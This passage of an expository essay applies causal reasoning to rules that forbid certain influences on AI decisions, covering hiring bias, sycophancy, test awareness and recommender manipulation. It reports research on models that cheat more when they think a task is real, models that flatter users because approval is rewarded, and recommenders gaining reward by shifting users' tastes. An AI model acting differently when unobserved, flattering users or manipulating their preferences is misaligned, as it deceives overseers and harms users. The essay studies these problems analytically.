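*LIBERTy* (2026) starts instead from a causal model and generates texts from it. In its artificial job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through features such as education and work experience. The researchers know the correct counterfactual only because they stipulated the causal model.

### Removing or fixing the internal representation

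A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, and revises that vector in dozens of layers. Researchers often look for a direction that distinguishes two groups in the space of these vectors. *Concept erasure* changes the vectors so that the distinction disappears.

The standard method, from *LEACE* (2023), guarantees that no weighted sum of the vector's entries predicts the concept better than a constant guess. This holds exactly when the two groups have the same average vector. LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves it. If we know each person's group, the formula is

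$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XA}\,\Sigma_{AA}^{+}\,(A - E[A])$$

where the first Σ is the covariance of the vector with group, and the second is the variance of group, here inverted.

Suppose X is just the mark and half the applicants belong to each group. Members of group 1 score ten points lower on average, so the formula gives X′ = Q + 10(A − ½). The first applicant's mark rises to 67, the second's rises to 60, and everyone in group 0 loses five points. This score differs only by a constant from Q + 10A, the score that satisfied counterfactual fairness. A builder who wanted only to remove the name penalty would therefore also have compensated for unequal schools.

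The builder could instead erase information about group only among people with the same qualifications. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a yes-or-no task label is correlated with a yes-or-no protected category, linear erasure can't remove the category both overall and within each task label without also destroying the linear information about the task. Builders therefore have to decide whether to keep the part of a qualification that correlates with group, the same choice that separates the name rule from counterfactual fairness.

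Erasure can also miss redundant encodings. If everyone in group 0 has a mark of 50 and members of group 1 have either 40 or 60 in equal numbers, both groups average 50, but each mark still reveals the person's group. Other internal vectors may also hold a copy of the information. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), training against one vector in a medical summariser made recorded gender harder to recover from that vector. Accuracy fell from 77% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%, and the protection was specific to that vector.

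### Editing hiring decisions

The best-known application to hiring is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). The researchers ran four open models on real IT résumés, changing the names to suggest different races and genders. Every prompt told the models to avoid bias, but when the researchers added details about a company, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black candidates.

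They then edited the models as follows:

1. Collect the internal states for white and Black people in a separate set of invented scenarios, and average them for each group.
2. Take the difference between the averages, adjust it for how much each entry normally varies, and scale it to a direction u of length one. Do the same for gender.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along u.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every state v to that midpoint, at every layer and every word.

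For each direction, the last step computes

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where the angle brackets measure how far v extends along u. After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others.

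Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added an affiliation with either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or with Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the same edit largely removed this preference. In the invented screener, the edit corresponds to fixing G instead of deleting the name.

An earlier attempt worked less well. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) searched a small model, Gemma 2B, for a set of directions that represented race. The best set had 500 dimensions out of 2,048. Replacing the values along those dimensions with their average over races cut the paper's measure of bias by 58% in college admissions and 38% in hiring. But when each applicant was described in a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit made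 the model reject almost everyone.

The contrast with Karvonen and Marks may come from the larger models, or from editing every layer and word instead of one layer at the last word. An edit that works on one prompt may not work on another.

### Is the internal direction race?

Nguyen and Tan's search relies on causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues propose in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) as a theoretical foundation for explaining neural networks. The high-level variable is the applicant's race as the model infers it, and the low-level variables are the model's internal states. Nguyen and Tan copy the values along the candidate directions when the model processes one applicant's file and insert them when it processes another's. If those directions encode race, the model should make the same decision as it would if the second applicant's name were changed. At the best layers, this held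 for 84% to 85% of pairs.

The search therefore finds whichever directions carry the effect of a name. If names also convey class, those directions may carry class too. Editing them doesn't change the applicant, who keeps the same race, schooling and mark. An internal "race" direction therefore resembles the employer's perception of race, or a signal that the model passes to its later layers, and is not the category itself.

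That signal may also be made up of several signals. Karvonen and Marks's college test suggests that names and colleges partly share a representation, though they acknowledge that colleges also convey prestige and region. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that direct and indirect cues activate a model's stereotype-related features unevenly. Nguyen and Tan's edit did little better than a crude baseline when the prompt stated the applicant's race outright. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) locates neurons that respond to stated categories but does not establish whether they also respond to implied ones.

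A forbidden attribute can also influence a decision through a related concept. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction for expertise in models' internal states and showed that shifting the states along it changes hiring decisions. If a model has already lowered its estimate of an applicant's expertise because of a name, removing race at a later layer does not undo that. Editing every layer reduces this risk, and paired tests with several racial cues can show whether any influence remains.

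### States the model would not reach by itself

Karvonen and Marks move every applicant to the midpoint between two groups, where there may be few real applicants. Setting the screener's flag to ½ has a similar effect. Everyone loses 2.5 points, so the first applicant scores 59.5 and misses the interview they would have gotten with G = 0. Setting everyone's flag to either 0 or ½ treats the groups equally. But if the program rejected any file with a flag other than 0 or 1, setting it to ½ would exclude everyone.

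Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common internal edits often produce states outside a model's normal range. Suppose normal states fill a circle of radius r. If we combine the horizontal position of one state with the vertical position of another, the result can lie r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

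The distinction is important in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, where Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with different names. The model approved 27.3% of applicants with white-associated names and 27.1% of those with Black-associated names. But inside the model, the average difference between the groups grew through the layers. Adding 40 times this difference to the middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for white-associated names into refusals, while edits in the other direction had little effect.

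Such large edits are weak evidence that race influences the model's ordinary decisions, which were nearly equal across races, but better evidence of a vulnerability. Tripathy and Buckmann also found a prompt that told the model to treat names and regional markers as signs of social credibility. Under that prompt, approval rates were 38% for white-associated names and 10% for Black-associated ones, a gap that a rule covering only one prompt would miss.

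Enforcing a rule requires less than explaining a model does. An edit can be acceptable even if it puts the model in a state it would never otherwise reach, as long as the edit removes the differences in paired tests and the decisions remain sound.

### What a complete rule states

The rule "Race must not influence the score" leaves six things unspecified. A complete rule states which groups to compare, which cues a tester varies, what stays fixed, which paths from group to output are allowed, which applications and instructions the rule covers, and how much difference is acceptable.

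The permitted paths need particular care when a system does more than one job. A chatbot may have to ignore a user's sex when suggesting a salary but use it when answering a medical question. Demir and colleagues labelled each pair of prompts by whether the answer should ignore the demographic difference, depend on it, or could do either. They acknowledge that these labels are contestable value judgements.

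Here are two complete rules for the screener with the internal flag:

| What the rule states | Rule against penalising cues | Rule about the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Group 0 and group 1 | Group 0 and group 1 |
| Cues varied | Name and college, separately and together | Name, college and mark |
| Held fixed | The mark | U, the background factor behind the mark |
| Permitted paths | Through the mark | None |
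| Population | Every mark combined with every name and college | Every applicant, assuming Q = 60 − 10A + U |
| Tolerance | No change in score | No change in score |
| A score that complies | Q | Q + 10A |

The screener always gives the same answer to the same application, so its tolerance can be zero. For a language model, the rule could allow as much change as paraphrases of similar length produce, but no consistent advantage for either group.

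## Forbidden influences that are not social categories

AI developers also tell their models to ignore features that have nothing to do with race or sex. Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave in a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI does the same in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026 around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. These documents contain, or come close to, three rules:

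- A user's stated opinion should not change a factual answer.
- A model should behave the same whether or not someone is testing it.
- A system should not gain by changing what its users want.

Holland's objection about identity doesn't apply to influences that are not social categories. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia could have thought otherwise and still been the same person, and people's tastes often change. The other objections may still apply, depending on how the feature reaches the system.

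| Feature | Where it is | What a tester can change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | In a sentence of the prompt | The sentence |
| Being tested | In who set the task and why, which the model infers from many cues | Some of the cues, or what the prompt says about testing |
| Users' preferences | In the users, partly because of what the system has shown them | What the system shows, and what its training rewards |

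### An opinion can be evidence

Developers call it *sycophancy* when a model tells users what they want to hear. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) worry that Claude could become "obsequious" and say that helpfulness doesn't mean "pleasing the user". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules of an earlier Model Spec. The website techyes reported that, under OpenAI's guidelines, ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however the user phrases the question.

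Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think it's Sydney." A tester can delete the opinion and leave an ordinary question. Consistency training uses pairs of prompts like this, one with the opinion and one without. The user's opinion isn't part of what makes Canberra the capital, so the constitutive objection doesn't apply either.

But now suppose the user saw a large black bird and gives a description that fits a crow and a raven equally well. The user adds, "I think it was a raven." By Bayes' rule,

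$$\frac{P(\text{raven} \mid \text{opinion})}{P(\text{crow} \mid \text{opinion})} = \frac{P(\text{raven})}{P(\text{crow})} \times \frac{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{raven})}{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{crow})}$$

The first fraction on the right is 1. If this user identifies 80% of crows and 80% of ravens correctly, the second is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the chance that the bird was a raven rises from 50% to 80%. A model that ignored the opinion would obey the rule and give a worse answer. In the question about Australia, the same fourfold change would lower odds of 9,999 to 1 against Sydney to about 2,500 to 1, and the answer would still be Canberra.

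A blanket rule against the influence of opinions is therefore clear, but it sometimes forbids a legitimate use of evidence. The rule's author can instead let an opinion affect the answer as evidence about the facts, but not as a sign of the answer the user wants. To separate the two influences, a tester can replace the user's opinion with "I hope it was a raven", which reveals little about the bird, or add to the prompt that the user never saw the bird and has only read the same description. If the model still favours ravens, it is probably not treating the user's words as evidence.

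Models can also infer opinions that users haven't stated. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models context from two weeks of conversations with 38 people, which tended to make the models agree with users more. Memory profiles produced the largest increases, up to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately from the context. Deleting the sentence that states an opinion can therefore leave the opinion inferable from the rest, just as an application with the name deleted can still list a college that reveals the same information. But invented conversations also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more sycophantic, so some of the effect may come from having a long context and not from the user's opinion.

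### When training rewards the forbidden influence

In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec discouraged this. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate agreement highly, a model can get more reward by adjusting its answers to their opinions.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general account of when this happens. A *policy* determines which decision a system makes from what it observes, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward. A policy responds to a variable X if, for some value x and some background factors ε,

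$$D_{x}(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

where D is the decision and the subscript marks an intervention that sets X to x. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt and colleagues proved that all optimal policies violate counterfactual fairness with respect to a protected category exactly when that category has a response incentive.

In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. An accurate predictor has to use the school, so race can have a response incentive even though it is not one of the predictor's inputs. Gender is an input but has no response incentive, because it adds no useful information.

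An analyst can find such cases in a causal diagram by deleting the arrows into the decision from any observation that can't help the system once it has the others. A response incentive is possible only if a path of arrows still leads from the feature to the decision. The university could remove the incentive to respond to race by hiding the school from the predictor, but the predictor would lose some accuracy. This method uses only the diagram, so it can't show how strong an incentive is.

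Suppose the builders of the invented screener train it to predict job performance, and performance depends only on the mark. The most accurate score is then the mark. Every optimal screener gives a different score when the group changes, because that changes the mark by ten points, but it doesn't deduct points for a name, which would make its predictions worse. If the builders instead train it to copy recruiters who penalise names, the optimal screener penalises them too.

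The same reasoning applies to users' opinions. If a model is rewarded only for accuracy, responding to the user's view of Australia's capital doesn't raise its reward when it can already answer correctly, but responding to the user's view about the bird does. If the reward also includes users' approval and gives it enough weight, every optimal model responds to both views. A developer could remove the influence of the view about the capital by changing the reward. But the most accurate model always responds to the view about the bird, which breaks a blanket rule against being influenced by users' opinions, so the developer has to narrow the rule or accept worse answers.

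The absence of a response incentive doesn't prove that a system complies. The university's predictor could use gender even without an incentive to, because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that earlier work on incentives covered only one system making one decision, which is much simpler than a long conversation.

### Behaving the same when tested

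In its constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to value "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Under OpenAI's current Model Spec, a model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real" even if the task looks like an evaluation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and wonders why it mentions only side effects.

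"Had this task not been a test" is ambiguous in much the same way as "had this applicant belonged to the other group". On the narrowest reading, we change only who sent the task and why. A tester could do this by resending a real user's request. With the same input and random seed, any model gives the same answer both times, so every model passes.

On the fullest reading, we change everything that would have been different in real use. The files might be messier, and the company might actually exist. If the testers planted the opportunity to cheat, that might also be missing, so a model that cheats in the test but not in real use may have had no chance to cheat in real use.

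On the most useful reading, we hold the task fixed and change only whether the model infers that it is a test, as we would change an employer's perception of race. This requires being a test to be separable from looking artificial, and it mostly is. Real users send odd requests, and a copy of a genuine request can be a test without looking like one. An artificial appearance is therefore evidence of a test, not part of what makes something a test.

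The planted opportunity is harder to separate, because removing it may leave nothing to test. The lack of real consequences is also harder to separate, because deleting a practice file is a different act from deleting someone's only copy, and it isn't obviously wrong for a model to treat them differently. Both companies deal with this by holding the supposed consequences fixed. OpenAI tells its models to treat side effects as real, and Anthropic tells Claude that it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real.

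Models do distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment at some layers of all six open-weight models it examined. In Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model classified 43% of transcripts as showing that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

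Researchers have tried to measure the effect by telling models that they are being tested, with mixed results:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change in how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles.
- *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, found that a note about testing greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models it tried.
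- In a quick experiment that its author calls tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that a similar note cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on one task from 34% to 7%. For the previous version the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

The models and tasks differed, which may explain the disagreement, but the notes may also have conveyed different things. Hsu and Arnesen found that agents' success rates changed substantially when the prompt stated the test's purpose, and that correct and incorrect statements changed them in opposite directions. The notes in the other two studies hinted at the test's purpose by mentioning that it concerned the model's behaviour. Such a note may convey more than the feature under test, just as a name can convey both race and class.

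A null result is also hard to interpret, because the model may already have suspected a test. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of the tasks it believes are real and 10% of those it believes are tests. If it already believes 90% of its tasks are tests, it cheats on 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% of all tasks. A note that convinces it every task is a test lowers this to 10%. The tester therefore measures a drop of only three percentage points, even though believing a task is a test lowers the model's cheating rate by thirty.

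The alternative is to compare tests with records of real use. Hsu and Arnesen did this for six models and found that all of them did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Such a comparison is better evidence about real use than a note, but its value depends on how comparable the situations are. An agent's task usually takes many steps, so testers who replay one must simulate how the outside world would have responded, and the simulation may itself look artificial.

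### Removing the gain from changing people's preferences

A recommender can get more clicks by learning what people like or by changing what they like. OpenAI's current Model Spec includes human agency among its five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, encouraged models to discuss political questions "without promoting any particular agenda". A developer who rewards a system for clicks may train it to work against both aims.

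Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. It can arise wherever a causal diagram has a path from the system's decision, through some variable, to its reward. Here the path runs from the posts the system shows, through users' opinions, to their clicks. A rule against increasing reward this way differs from the other rules because it forbids a path out of the decision instead of a path into it.

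Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to cut this path during training:

1. Mark the *delicate* variable Z, here users' preferences. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say which values deserve a reward and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it.
2. Choose a default action and work out what the preferences would be if the system took it.
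3. Calculate the reward for each possible action as if it had left preferences at that default value, while letting everything else respond normally.
4. Train the system to maximise this reward instead of the actual one.

With a for an action, ā for the default and R for the reward, the ordinary and path-specific objectives are

$$E[R(a, Z(a))] \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[R(a, Z(\bar{a}))]$$

The second is a nested counterfactual. It measures the effect of the action along every path except the forbidden one.

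Suppose a recommender shows a user one video today and one tomorrow. The user clicks on documentaries 60% of the time and on angry political videos 50% of the time. Watching an angry video today would raise the click rate for angry videos to 90% tomorrow, while watching a documentary would change neither rate. The default action is to show a documentary. Tomorrow the system will show whichever video is more likely to get a click.

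| Video shown today | Expected clicks, ordinary objective | Expected clicks, preferences held at default |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Angry video | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

The ordinary objective favours the angry video, even though the user likes it less today, because it makes a click tomorrow more likely. The path-specific objective does not count that change, so it favours the documentary. If the user's friends later get them interested in angry videos, the system can still respond, because it starts each decision from the user's current preferences.

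### Influence without an incentive

Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but the user already clicks on angry videos 70% of the time. With preferences held at the default, an angry video today is worth 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 clicks and a documentary is worth 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The system shows the angry video because the user already likes it. It gets no credit for changing the user's preferences, but the user's click rate on angry videos still rises to 90% as a result.

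A system can therefore influence something without having any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a robot fetching ice cream. The short path earns ten points and the long path earns one, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A robot trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path. But if one of its occasional random actions knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path.

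Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Path-specific training slowed this drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the system chose articles at random. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues think political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face influences in many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

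A developer could instead forbid any change in preferences, but a system rewarded for keeping preferences constant would get more reward by hiding anything that might create a new interest.

The constitutive objection is stronger here than for opinions or tests. The simulation treats users' loyalty to the service as a variable separate from their preferences, which the system may try to increase. But wanting to come back is arguably a preference too. If someone returns because they have come to like angry videos, we can't hold that taste fixed while letting their loyalty grow. Farquhar and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to divide a real situation into variables, and that deciding which are delicate is an ethical choice.

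People's taste in videos also depends on the videos they have seen, so no user's preferences are free of influence. The default therefore has to be the preferences the user would have formed from some other selection of videos, such as a random one, and whoever writes the rule has to choose that selection.

The path-specific effect is also hard to estimate. As with other nested counterfactuals, experiments can't identify it beyond a single step, so calculating it requires a simulation or further assumptions. But a training objective can remove the incentive even if the estimate is wrong, as long as the estimated preferences don't depend on what the system does. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. If that model also learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had changed, the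 incentive could return.

The total influence on preferences is easier to measure. A company could randomly assign some users to the recommender and others to the default selection, then compare their tastes a few months later. It would need a way to measure tastes other than counting clicks on what each group was shown.
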